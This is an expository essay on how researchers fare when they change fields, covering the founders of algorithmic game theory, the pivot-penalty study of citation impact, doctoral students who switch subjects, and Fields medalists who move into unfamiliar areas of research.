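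In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Their first version, from 2006, covered games with four players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to games with two. If no fast algorithm can solve every problem in PPAD, then no fast algorithm can find an equilibrium for every game.

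### Do the hardness results still hold?

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), an assumption behind many results about hard problems. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis held that the exponent must grow in proportion to *n*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the exponent of the new algorithms, up to a constant factor, as

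*n × log log n / √(log n)*

This grows more slowly than *n*, but only slightly.

The theorem of Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou did not use ETH, so the refutation does not affect it. The refutation matters more for later work on approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein assumed a version of ETH for PPAD, which concerns the search through rooms instead of logical formulas, and showed that even approximate equilibria can take more than polynomial time to find in two-player games. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the new algorithms do not directly contradict this version, because its original wording already allows for savings of that size. Rubinstein's result therefore stands, although the refutation of ETH is a reason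 to be less confident in similar assumptions.

Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, derived a sharper bound in September by assuming the PPAD version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD. OpenAI has announced a proof of PCP for PPAD, so the bound would depend only on the PPAD version of ETH.

One earlier result can no longer rely on ETH. Researchers had used ETH to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff for the players. But their proof implies that such an algorithm would solve satisfiability problems in roughly 2 to the power √*n* steps, far fewer than the new algorithms need. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out exponents such as *n*⁰·⁹⁹ and therefore √*n*. The result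 still holds under that hypothesis.

### The founders

The table lists the people behind the four papers, with their ages where known and their career stage when the first conference version appeared.

| Researcher | Paper | Career stage | Standing in computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christos Papadimitriou | Worst-case equilibria, 1999 | Age 49, 23 years past doctorate | Eminent, complexity theory |
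| Elias Koutsoupias | Worst-case equilibria, 1999 | 5 years past doctorate | Rising, online algorithms |
| Noam Nisan | Mechanism design, 1999 | Age 37, about 11 years past doctorate | Established, randomness and communication |
| Amir Ronen | Mechanism design, 1999 | Doctoral student | None yet |
| Éva Tardos | Selfish routing, 2000 | Age 43, 16 years past doctorate | Eminent, network algorithms |
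| Tim Roughgarden | Selfish routing, 2000 | Age 25, doctoral student | None yet |
| Paul Goldberg | Nash equilibria, 2006 | About 14 years past doctorate | Established, theory of machine learning |
| Constantinos Daskalakis | Nash equilibria, 2006 | Age 25, doctoral student | None yet |

Only Papadimitriou was senior, and he had started moving toward economics eight years before the 1999 paper on worst-case equilibria. He and Mihalis Yannakakis published a paper on the value of information in group decisions in 1991, when he was about 42, and one on the limits of players' reasoning in 1994. He kept publishing on other subjects throughout, so the eight years are a poor guide to how long he would have needed if he had done nothing else.

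Nisan and Tardos probably moved faster. Nisan had worked on a system for trading computer time over the internet shortly before his paper with Ronen. Tardos was an authority on network flows, and she could use much of what she already knew because a traffic equilibrium is a network flow.

Ronen, Roughgarden and Daskalakis did their doctorates in the new subject, so they never switched fields. Roughgarden and Daskalakis became two of its leading figures, and Daskalakis won the Nevanlinna Prize, a major award in mathematical computer science, for work that the International Mathematical Union credited with transforming the understanding of computation in markets and auctions. Their careers show that the subject was a good one for a talented student to enter, but not how established scientists perform after switching into it. On each of the four papers, an established researcher worked with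 a current or former doctoral student.

### Why the move was short

Theoretical computer science and game theory both consist largely of theorems about precisely defined models. Mathematicians, including John von Neumann and Nash, had created much of game theory, so a theoretical computer scientist could read it without first learning a new kind of mathematics. Nisan and Ronen cite a graduate economics textbook for a basic principle they rely on, and thank several specialists in game theory and economics for discussions. Newcomers did not have to collect data or, as Delbrück did, learn laboratory techniques. They could check a proof alone, and its correctness did not depend on who had written it.

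The computer scientists also brought methods that economists had rarely used. Economists typically asked whether an equilibrium was efficient and how to change the rules if it was not, while computer scientists asked how far from efficient it could be in the worst case and how long it would take to compute. These questions led to many problems that nobody had tried, so the computer scientists did not have to compete with economists on the problems economists knew best.

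Economists had already done some work on computation. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to find equilibria with certain desirable properties, such as a high total payoff. In 1995, four years before Nisan and Ronen's paper, the economist Hal Varian discussed rules for automated bidders in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, presented at a computing workshop. But these were scattered contributions, and the computer scientists made a research program out of them.

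### What economists made of it

In 2012 the papers on worst-case equilibria, selfish routing and mechanism design shared the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science. *The Gödel Prize 2012* (2012), the citation from the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science, credits them with founding a subject that has "greatly enriched both fields." All six committee members were computer scientists, so the prize is weak evidence of what economists thought.

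Game theorists, many of whom are economists, were also welcoming. According to MDWiki's *Kalai Prize*, the Game Theory Society gave its first prize for work joining game theory and computer science to Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou in 2008. The Game Theory Society (2012) congratulated the Gödel winners and noted that Papadimitriou sat on its council. Vohra (2016) reports in *Knuth Prize Awarded to Pioneer of Algorithmic Game Theory* that Nisan was also on the council by the time he won the Knuth Prize, another computer science award.

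The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published Nisan and Ronen's paper and later a special issue of work from three computer science conferences (Devanur, Hartline and Roughgarden, 2019, *Introduction to the Special Issue*). Game theorists are only a small part of the economics profession, though, and there is less evidence that computer scientists influenced other economists.

The result on Nash equilibria was the most direct challenge to economists. Daskalakis argued that if computers cannot find an equilibrium, real markets have probably not reached one either. Equitable Growth, an economics research organization, recommended an article about this argument in a *Must-read* post. Economists still use Nash equilibrium as a standard tool, and they have reasons to. The theorem is about the hardest games, while ordinary markets may have features that make equilibria easy to find. For instance,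 fast algorithms have existed for decades for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

Economists can also reply, less convincingly, that an equilibrium describes where a market settles, whether or not anyone calculates it. If a market always settled quickly, a computer could simulate it step by step and find the equilibrium quickly too.

Economists have also criticized the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, although economists invented it. In 2006 Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom explained why sellers seldom use it to auction many related items at once. It can bring in very little money, and bidders can exploit it by colluding or by bidding under several names. A theorem that bidding honestly is each bidder's best policy does not rule out these problems.

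### Auctions in practice

Search engines sell advertising space through auctions that run every time someone types a query. These auctions became an obvious application for the new field. Engineers at the search companies designed the usual format, in which each advertiser pays the next bid below its own. Economists then produced the best-known analysis of it. The announcement *Prize in Game Theory and Computer Science to Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz* (2013) names two 2007 papers, one by those three and the other by Varian, both published in economics journals.

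The format needed analysis because an advertiser can gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Suppose the top position on the page brings ten clicks and the second brings nine, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $5. If all bid honestly, the first pays $8 a click and makes 10 × ($10 − $8) = $20. If it bids $7 instead, it drops to second place, pays $5 a click and makes 9 × ($10 − $5) = $45. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, it would do best by bidding honestly.

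Computer scientists had a clearer practical role in the US government's auction of television frequencies in 2016 and 2017. The Federal Communications Commission bought broadcasting rights from some stations, moved others to new channels and sold the freed spectrum to wireless companies. Economists, including Milgrom and Ilya Segal, led the design. At each step, the auctioneer had to check whether the remaining stations would fit into the remaining channels without interference, an NP-complete problem. A team under Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist who works on game theory, wrote software that did this fast enough for the auction to run. The team supplied the expertise in computation that the economists needed, without having to replace their theory.

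### A switch or a new field?

The established founders took up new problems and changed much of what they read, but they kept their methods and stayed in computer science departments. They presented most of their work at computer science conferences. By 2007 they had their own textbook, *Algorithmic Game Theory*, which Nisan, Roughgarden, Tardos and Vijay Vazirani edited. This looks more like founding a field between computer science and economics than switching into economics.

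The distinction affects how much other scientists can learn from their success. The founding papers' referees and the Gödel Prize committee were mostly colleagues who already knew the authors and valued the same kind of theorem. A computer scientist who set out to explain unemployment would have had to satisfy economists about data, institutions and the realism of the model, and a reputation for proving theorems would have helped much less.

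## How does impact change as researchers move further from their earlier work?

The computer scientists who did well in economics chose problems that suited methods they already had. Records of millions of papers suggest this was sensible. The further a new paper lies from its authors' earlier work, the less likely other researchers are to cite it heavily. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, Nature, 2025), the main study of this effect, covers nearly all fields of science and tests whether moving away from earlier work causes the fall in impact.

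### Measuring a pivot

Hill and colleagues judge what a paper is about by the journals it cites. For each author, they count the references to each journal in that person's papers from the previous three years, and then they do the same for the new paper. Each set of counts is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow. Pivot size depends on the angle between the two arrows:

*pivot size = 1 − cosine of the angle between old and new references*

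The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, which happens when the new paper cites none of the journals that the author cited before.

Suppose a researcher's recent papers contain 30 references to journal A and 40 to journal B. As a vector, these counts have length √(30² + 40²) = 50. If the new paper cites only journal A, the cosine between the old and new references is 30/50 = 0.6, so the pivot size is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A new paper that cites only journal B has a pivot size of 0.2, because the researcher cited B more often in the past. One that cites only journal C has a pivot size of 1. If a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average their pivot sizes.

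Three COVID-19 papers from 2020 illustrate different pivot sizes. A researcher who had studied coronaviruses in camels published on how to isolate the new coronavirus, with a pivot size of 0.18. Another, who had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza, published on a COVID-19 vaccine and scored 0.51. A third, who had written about the statistics of urban crime and the spread of viruses through networks, published on forecasting the epidemic and scored 0.95.

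The pivot size of 0.95 in the last example may greatly overstate how much the researcher's methods changed, because mathematics that describes how one burglary leads to others can also describe how one infection leads to others. A mathematician who applies a familiar theory to a new subject can likewise have a pivot size close to 1.

Some large pivots might be errors, because databases sometimes merge two people with the same name. Hill and colleagues checked ten authors with pivot sizes above 0.95 against their CVs and online profiles, and found that all ten had written the high-pivot papers attributed to them.

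### The size of the penalty

Impact fell as researchers moved further from their earlier work. The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and counts a paper as a hit if it ranks in the top 5 percent by impact. Of the papers closest to the researchers' earlier work, 7.4 percent were hits, compared with 2.2 percent of those furthest from it. Other measures of success also fell.

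| Measure | Lowest pivot sizes | Highest pivot sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | About 30% above | About 55% below |
| Average citation rank in the field and year | 58th percentile | 36th percentile |
| Preprints that reached publication within five years | Nearly all | About two-thirds |

The last row comes from 1.07 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal accepts them. It matters because the other rows leave out work that never reached publication. If only two-thirds of high-pivot preprints appear in print, and 2.2 percent of those become hits, the hit rate for all of them is roughly

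*2/3 × 2.2% ≈ 1.5%*

Part of the gap arises because researchers who pivot a lot differ from those who don't. The raw hit rate was 7.4 percent for papers with the lowest pivot sizes and 2.2 percent for those with the highest, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. Compared with each researcher's own average, the hit rate was about 2.1 points higher for the lowest-pivot papers and 1.8 points lower for the highest, a gap of 3.9 points. In a separate sample from 2005 to 2010, adding a constant for each author made the slope 45 percent less steep. Differences between researchers therefore seem to explain between a quarter and a half of the raw penalty, and the rest remains when researchers are compared with themselves.

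Hill and colleagues compared the tenth of papers with the lowest pivot sizes to the tenth with the highest. The low-pivot papers were about three times as likely to rank in the top 10 percent by citations, and about seven times as likely to rank in the top 0.1 percent. If large pivots usually disappointed but occasionally succeeded spectacularly, high-pivot papers would be more common among the most cited work than among merely good work, but they were less common. Scientists do sometimes write extremely influential papers far from their earlier work, but less often than scientists who stay close to theirs.

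Inventors show the same pattern. Hill and colleagues measured pivots in about 1.7 million US patents from 1980 to 2015, using technology classes instead of journals, and found that patents with larger pivots were less likely to be highly cited. Among some 800,000 patents that belonged to publicly traded companies, those with larger pivots also had lower estimated market value, based on how the company's share price moved on the day the patent was issued.

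The penalty for moving further from earlier work has grown over the decades. Impact fell with distance in 93.5 percent of 153 scientific fields, and the decline became steeper over time in 88 percent of them, which is what a growing burden of knowledge would produce. The ten fields where impact did not fall with distance are small and together contain 0.18 percent of papers. The three largest are in computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware. Researchers there publish much of their work at conferences, and databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, so someone who never changes topic can appear to pivot every year. The larger computing fields do show the penalty, but pivot size is a less reliable measure in any subject that relies on conferences, such as machine learning.

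### Do experienced researchers lose more?

Hill and colleagues estimated how the penalty varies with career age, which they count from a researcher's first publication in any field. For papers published in 2010, the change in the hit rate as pivot size goes from 0 to 1, in percentage points, was

*−6.44 − 0.105 × career age*

The penalty is slightly larger for senior scientists, at 9.1 points 25 years into a career compared with 7.0 points five years in.

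That estimate compares different people, but Hill and colleagues also compared researchers with themselves, using only authors who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. In this comparison, the loss from a pivot was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 points in years four to nine, and 3.1 points from the tenth year on. The differences are within the margin of error, so they do not establish that experience reduces the loss. But there is no sign that experience increases it, and on this evidence alone an employer has little reason to expect a much larger loss for a 55-year-old than for a 35-year-old.

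### Researchers pushed or pulled into new topics

Comparing each researcher's papers with one another cannot rule out that some researchers pivot because their old ideas have run out. Hill and colleagues therefore used retractions as a natural experiment. When a journal withdraws a paper, usually because of error or misconduct, scientists who were building on it have a reason to change topics.

One study identified 164,988 researchers who had cited at least one of 13,455 retracted papers before the retraction, excluding anyone who had written one of those papers. It compared them with 162,793 researchers who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journals and years. After the retractions, the exposed researchers' average pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited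 a retracted paper at least twice, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points. Researchers who had relied more on the retracted work moved further from their earlier topics and saw a larger drop in hit rate, which is good evidence that leaving a topic under pressure lowers impact.

The test is much less informative about the size of the effect. If retractions reduced impact only by making people move, the loss from a full pivot would be the fall in the hit rate divided by the rise in pivot size:

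*−0.4 / 0.025 = −16 percentage points*

This loss is about four times the one Hill and colleagues found in an ordinary comparison of researchers with themselves, and more than three times the hit rate of an average paper. People who leave a topic under pressure may do worse than people who choose to leave. A retraction can also do direct damage, for example by casting doubt on methods the researcher still uses.

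A smaller test in psychology has the same problem, but more severely. In 2015 a large project reported that researchers who repeated studies from 100 psychology papers failed to get the same results for 64 of them. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited those papers. Their pivot size rose by 0.014 and their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. Dividing the fall by the rise, as before, gives a loss of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible, so at least part of the fall must have come from chance or from something other than the pivot.

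COVID-19 drew scientists to a new topic, and they published about 95,500 papers on it in 2020. These papers had not had time to collect many citations, so Hill and colleagues scored each one by the share of its journal's papers that had become hits between 2000 and 2019. Researchers who had moved further from their earlier work to study COVID-19 tended to publish in journals with lower scores. This was true of large and small teams, and of teams with and without new co-authors. Papers further from the researchers' earlier work were also less likely to acknowledge a grant, but lack of money does not explain the lower scores, because the same pattern appeared among papers with grants.

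The penalty for moving further from earlier work appeared in 59.5 percent of fields among COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5 percent among other papers from the same year. Small samples in some fields may account for part of the difference. Newcomers may also have had less to catch up on, because nobody had years of experience with the new virus. Physicists who took up phage research in the 1940s were in a similar position.

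### Reputation or expertise?

The penalty may arise because specialists overlook good papers by newcomers, or because newcomers don't yet know enough to write good papers. The distinction matters to an employer because a company can more easily make sure that its own staff read a newcomer's work than supply years of missing knowledge.

Hill and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of audience and reputation by comparing papers that the same person published in the same journal. These papers have roughly the same editors and readers, so the author's reputation should matter less. The penalty for moving further from earlier work was 26 percent less steep than in a comparison of the same authors' papers across all journals. Taken at face value, this suggests that audience and reputation explain about a quarter of the penalty for a given researcher and that something else explains the rest.

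The comparison separates reputation from quality only approximately. A journal such as Nature has readers in many fields, and a physicist may be well known to some of them but not to others, so some of the effect of reputation remains. The comparison also removes some real differences in quality, because a very weak paper often fails to get into the author's usual journal.

Two other results support missing expertise as the explanation. The penalty already appears in the first three years of a career, when a researcher has little reputation to lose. The market value of patents also falls with pivot size, and investors presumably care more about whether an invention will make money than about the inventor's reputation among specialists.

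Reference lists hint at what the newcomers lack. A pair of journals is conventional if researchers often cite the two together and novel if they rarely do. Earlier research found that the most cited papers usually combine many conventional pairs with a few novel ones. High-pivot papers tend to have the novel pairs without the conventional ones, as if the newcomers had brought something new but had not built on existing work in the field.

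Conventionality explains only part of the drop in impact. When Hill and colleagues compared papers that were almost equally conventional, full pivots still had a hit rate about 10 percentage points lower. Much of what newcomers lack therefore doesn't show up in the journals they cite. It may be the kind of knowledge Luria gave Delbrück, such as which question is open and which experiment could settle it.

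*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) offers some evidence on how such knowledge might build up. Alnor distinguishes specialization, the share of a team's earlier work that concerns a topic, from experience, the amount of that work. For example, a scientist whose five papers are all on asthma is more specialized in asthma than one with 30 asthma papers out of 60, but has only a sixth of the experience.

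Alnor measured team specialization and experience in 992,519 biomedical papers from 2000 to 2008. Teams whose specialization was one standard deviation above average were 55 percent more likely to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations than teams one standard deviation below. The same gap in experience made teams 133 percent more likely to do so. Alnor also compared papers by the same team in the same year, in case better teams just have more experience. Experience still made about twice as much difference as specialization.

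If experience in a field matters more than specialization, that is fairly good news for someone changing fields. Twenty years in physics make a biologist less specialized in biology, but they don't reduce the biology experience that person has gained since. Alnor's estimates also imply that each doubling of experience raises the odds of a top paper by about 24 percent. Going from two papers to four would then help as much as going from 20 to 40, so a newcomer would improve fastest at the beginning. However, Alnor assumed these diminishing returns rather than testing for them, and the teams were not made up of people who had changed fields.

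### A first paper is not a field switch

Pivot size compares a paper with what its author was doing shortly before, so it falls automatically when a newcomer stays in the new field. Suppose that a physicist's recent papers cite physics journals only, with 40 references to journal A. The physicist then writes a biology paper with 30 references, all to journal C. Its pivot size is 1. The next paper also cites only C, but the comparison now includes 40 references to A and 30 to C, and the pivot size is

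*1 − 30 / √(40² + 30²) = 0.4*

Three years after a physicist switches to biology, the physics papers drop out of the comparison and the pivot size is 0. A celebrated biology paper written after that counts as a hit with no pivot.

The pivot penalty mainly measures the impact of a researcher's first paper or two in a new field. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis using all of an author's earlier work instead of the last three years, and the penalty remained. But they did not separate researchers who stayed in a new field from those who wrote one paper there and returned to their old field. Those who stay have much more reason to learn the new subject properly.

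Hill and colleagues come closest to measuring a field switch with an estimate for papers that take an author into a new one of 22 broad fields. These papers have an average pivot size of about 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for others. Hill and colleagues calculate that this difference lowers the hit rate by about two percentage points, or roughly 40 percent, based on the overall relationship between pivot size and hits. That relationship includes differences between people who pivot and people who don't, so the loss for any one researcher is probably smaller. The estimate also covers only researchers' first papers in a new field.

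The anonymous evaluator mentioned earlier, who wrote for the Unjournal, an organizer of public reviews of research papers, praised the breadth of the data but thought that an earlier version of the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). This objection is fair, because citations to a researcher's first paper in a new field would not reflect some of those benefits. By writing a first paper that few people cite, a researcher may learn what is needed to write a good fifth one, or may introduce a method that specialists then use better.

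The evaluator's more technical concerns now seem less serious. Hill and colleagues find a similar penalty whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, though some work could still take decades to be recognised. When they measure pivots using 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals, most pivots look smaller, but the penalty remains. It is harder to rule out an effect of changing journal preferences.

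### Physicists who gained by changing direction

*Become a better you*, by Yu and colleagues, seems at first to contradict the pivot penalty. It compared the topics of the first eight and last eight papers by each of 14,726 physicists who had published at least 16 papers in American Physical Society journals, then grouped the physicists by how much their topics had changed. Groups with larger changes had a larger share of physicists whose later papers received more citations than their early ones. The gain remained after adjusting for differences in citation rates between fields, so a move to fashionable subjects does not fully explain it. Changing direction did not affect how fast the physicists published.

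Across groups of physicists, the correlation between the size of the change and the share who improved was 0.78. Averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the variation among individuals, so a change of direction may still predict poorly how any one physicist will do.

The sample also suffers from survivorship bias, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Physicists count as having changed direction only if they published enough papers on the new topics. Someone who published one paper on a new subject and gave up is either missing from the data or appears to have hardly moved. The data also cannot distinguish physicists who left a declining subject from those who found a good use for their old knowledge in a new one.

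Most changes were also gradual and fairly small. In *Explore with caution*, Aleta, Meloni and colleagues (2019) examined 181,397 authors in the same society's journals and found that most stayed within one of ten broad areas, such as nuclear physics or astronomy. A physicist who left for molecular biology would have stopped publishing in these journals and so dropped out of both studies.

Zeng and colleagues, in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, used the same society's journals and found what looks like the reverse. They counted a switch whenever a paper differed in topic from the one before. Among 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each, those with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage of their careers. Zeng and colleagues suggest that frequent switching may make a scientist look less like a leader in any one subject, in which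 case reputation would partly explain the result.

A simple example shows why the two results are compatible. Suppose two physicists each write 16 papers. The first writes eight on superconductors and then eight on lasers. By the measure that Yu and colleagues use, this is the largest possible change of direction, but it takes only one switch. The second alternates between the two subjects and switches 15 times, but doesn't change direction, because the first eight papers cover the same mixture as the last eight. Yu and colleagues found no correlation between the two measures across their sample.

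Moving once and staying may therefore be better than going back and forth. According to Alnor's review of earlier work, Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues found something similar among biomedical researchers. Their citations were higher when they concentrated on a few topics within a three-year period, and rose when those topics changed from one period to the next. This favors switching fields over occasionally visiting a new one, though the evidence comes from people who moved between topics within a discipline and kept publishing.

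### Changing subject before a doctorate

Doctoral students who change subject do make a lasting move, since they spend years in the new field. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analyzed 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject. The researchers measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the words in their scientists' abstracts, and a move from physics to astronomy is about average on this measure.

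Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower grades, but grades do not fully explain why they had more difficulty getting in. After adjusting for academic record and other characteristics, Xiang and colleagues found that an average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 percent. This relative fall of 5.3 percent is about the same as the effect of a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. The disadvantage seemed smaller for applicants with a letter of recommendation from someone in the new field, although this result was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance.

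The difference was larger after enrollment. At any point in the program, students who had made an average change of subject were graduating at a rate 10.7 percent lower than comparable students who had not changed. They may have taken longer, dropped out more often, or both. Yet Xiang and colleagues found no difference in the number of papers or citations between the two groups. Students who had changed subject were also no more likely to be in the top fifth of their class for papers or citations, so there was no sign that changing subject led to the occasional great success that might justify the risk.

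Students who changed subject graduated at lower rates but had similar publication records, which suggests that changing subject may mainly slow students down. This is tentative, because admissions committees had already turned away the applicants they thought least prepared, and the average applicant who changed subject might have done worse than those who got in. Xiang and colleagues also matched students to papers by name and assumed that the 28 percent with no match had published nothing, which could hide a modest difference in publications between the groups.

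Unlike established scientists, doctoral students have no reputation to lose. Their gaps in knowledge are also less noticeable because everyone around them is learning too, and they can take courses to fill those gaps. But they bring much less expertise than a senior physicist or mathematician does, and have had less practice at research of any kind.

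## What happens when leading mathematicians change fields?

Fields medalists bring far more reputation and expertise to a new field than doctoral students do, and most have decades of work ahead because they win before they turn 40. In an NBER working paper, Borjas and Doran found that medalists wrote fewer papers after the award than before it and spent much more of their time on unfamiliar subjects.

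### Winners and near misses

Output might fall after the medal because mathematicians slow down with age, so Borjas and Doran needed a group of similar people who had not won. Such people exist because winning depends partly on luck. The committee awards only two to four medals every four years, and a mathematician's date of birth can decide whether they are eligible. Oded Schramm was about three weeks too old for the 2002 medals.

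Borjas and Doran listed 92 mathematicians who had not won the Fields Medal but had won at least one of six other major prizes. The Abel and Wolf prizes honor work in any part of mathematics, usually late in a career. The other four prizes cover algebra, analysis, geometry and Fourier series, and Borjas and Doran counted them only if the winner was under 40. They could not confirm birth dates for six people, which left 86. From these they chose the 43 whose papers from the years they were eligible for the medal had received the most citations per year. They compared these "contenders" with 47 medalists, using each contender's last year of eligibility in place of a medal year.

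Between the ages of 20 and 39, medalists averaged 3.3 papers a year and contenders 3.4. Between 40 and 59, medalists averaged 2.9 and contenders 4.1. A simple difference-in-differences gives

*(2.9 − 3.3) − (4.1 − 3.4) = −1.1 papers a year*

Most of this gap between the medalists and the contenders arose because the contenders began publishing more. The medalists' output fell by only 0.4 papers a year. After adjusting for age, calendar year and differences among individuals, Borjas and Doran estimate that the medalists lost 1.4 papers a year relative to the contenders. When they exclude years in which a mathematician published nothing, the relative loss is about 24 percent.

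János Kollár, who served on the 2014 Fields Medal committee, objected in *Is There a Curse of the Fields Medal?* to Borjas and Doran including winners of the Abel and Wolf prizes in their comparison group. Committees usually award these prizes to people well over 40, so mathematicians who stay productive are more likely to win them. His objection is a good one, and when Borjas and Doran removed these winners, the estimated loss shrank from 1.4 papers a year to 0.9. It was about one paper a year when they instead used invited speakers at the main international mathematics congress as the comparison group.

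The medalists' later papers also attracted about 11 fewer citations each, relative to the contenders. Borjas and Doran call a year a "home run" if a mathematician's papers from that year average more citations than those of 99.5 percent of mathematicians. The medalists' chance of a home run fell by 7.5 percentage points, according to the table in the working paper. The text gives 15.6, but the lower figure is almost certainly right. An earlier draft had 15.6 in both places, so Borjas and Doran probably updated the table and forgot the text. Their estimates using congress speakers range from 6.5 to 7.8 points.

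### Leaving the comfort zone

The American Mathematical Society's database assigns every paper to one of 73 fields. Borjas and Doran took the two fields each mathematician had published in most before the medal year and added the 15 fields most closely related to each. They measured relatedness by how often papers in one field cite papers in another. They counted a paper outside this group of up to 30 fields as cognitive mobility.

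Before the medal year, about 5 percent of papers by both medalists and contenders fell outside the mathematician's original field. Afterward, the share rose to 25 percent for medalists and 10 percent for contenders.

Medalists have more freedom to experiment because their reputations are secure. Stanislav Smirnov, who won in 2010, said the medal's prestige lets winners take on high-risk projects. Medalists might also publish less because they feel only major results are worthy of them. But Kollár points out that this should lead to fewer but better papers, and that citations per paper also fell.

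### Does switching explain half of the fall?

Borjas and Doran attribute about half of the 24 percent fall in output to work in unfamiliar fields. They start from an output of four papers a year. If the medal raises the share of unfamiliar papers by 15 percentage points, a medalist writes

*0.15 × 4 = 0.6*

more such papers a year. A paper in an unfamiliar field comes 0.16 to 0.23 years later than it otherwise would, or about 0.2 years. The lost time is then

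*0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years*

or 12 percent of each year, which is half of 24 percent.

The arithmetic is a fair approximation, but the inputs are uncertain. Medalists averaged 3.1 papers a year over their careers, so a baseline of four is high. Borjas and Doran also tried six definitions of an unfamiliar field, each with its own estimates of extra switching and delay. Repeating the calculation for all six gives a share of 41 to 61 percent at four papers a year, and 31 to 46 percent at three.

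The 24 percent figure also leaves out years without papers, which became more common among medalists after the award. With those years included, the loss is 1.4 papers, or about 35 percent of a four-paper baseline, and switching would explain only a third of the loss.

It is also unclear whether unfamiliar subjects caused the delays. Cédric Villani, another 2010 medalist, blamed the fall in winners' productivity on constant invitations to juries, ceremonies and television programs. If medalists tend to try new subjects in the years when they are busiest with such duties, the duties caused some of the delay.

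However, the calculation misses projects that fail. A medalist who studies biology for two years and gives up has lost two years of output without publishing a paper in an unfamiliar field. Half is therefore a reasonable guess, but the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds.

### Why the delay is not a learning time

Borjas and Doran measured the time since the author's previous paper on any subject, not since the author began studying the new one. A delay of 0.16 to 0.23 years, or eight to twelve weeks, therefore does not mean that a leading mathematician can learn a new field in three months. Suppose a topologist spends three years learning biology while publishing a topology paper every three months. If the first biology paper appears five months after the last topology paper, the measured delay is the extra two months.

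The estimate also averages a mathematician's first paper in an unfamiliar field with all their later papers there, which should be easier to write. Most of the 73 fields are branches of mathematics, so many of these papers would have required new theorems and techniques but not a new way of doing research.

Some of these field changes may not have required much learning. Borjas and Doran found that medalists became 75 percent more likely, relative to contenders, to publish outside pure mathematics. Their list of outside fields includes biology, statistics and computer science, but also mathematics education and "History and biography." Eminent mathematicians often write obituaries of their colleagues, which may account for some of the apparent exploration.

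The database is also poorly suited to measuring the value of work outside mathematics, because it counts only citations made since 2000 in a limited set of journals. A medalist's paper that engineers cite heavily in their own journals may still look like a failure. Borjas and Doran acknowledge that papers outside mathematics may benefit society by bringing exceptional talent to neglected questions. Kollár adds that medalists would probably have continued to do first-rate work in their old fields, so a move is worthwhile for society only if they bring something original to the new one. Borjas and Doran did not examine how often that happens.

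### Mathematicians who moved away from Soviet émigrés

The medalists chose to explore, but Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, studied a natural experiment that gave other mathematicians a reason to leave their fields. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them settled in the United States. They were concentrated in certain subjects, such as differential equations, which had accounted for nearly 18 percent of Soviet papers but only about 5 percent of American ones.

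Borjas and Doran labeled the ten largest Soviet fields "Soviet-style" and followed 34,318 American mathematicians who first published before 1992. Those who started in Soviet-style fields wrote 30 to 35 percent of their later papers outside those fields in the 1980s, and about 50 percent by 2005. Mathematicians who started elsewhere showed no similar increase in switching, and the difference between the two groups' increases was about 12 percentage points after adjustments.

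Mathematicians in other countries also left these fields, although the influx there was proportionally smaller. Weighted by papers published, the émigrés increased the supply of mathematicians by 3.4 percent in the United States and 2.0 percent elsewhere. Assuming the effect is proportional to this increase, Borjas and Doran calculate that the influx accounts for about 7.5 of the 12 points. The rest may reflect changes in mathematics that affected every country.

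The table shows the average gap between a mathematician's first paper in the other group of fields and the paper before it.

| Direction of the move | Before 1992 | After 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Out of Soviet-style fields | 2.3 years | 5.1 years |
| Into Soviet-style fields | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |

These gaps are much longer than the medalists' delay of about ten weeks, partly because they are total times, while the medalists' delay is additional time. Even after adjusting for individual differences, a first paper in the other group took about nine months longer than another paper would have before 1992. This estimate covers only first papers, and most of the authors were much less productive than a Fields medalist.

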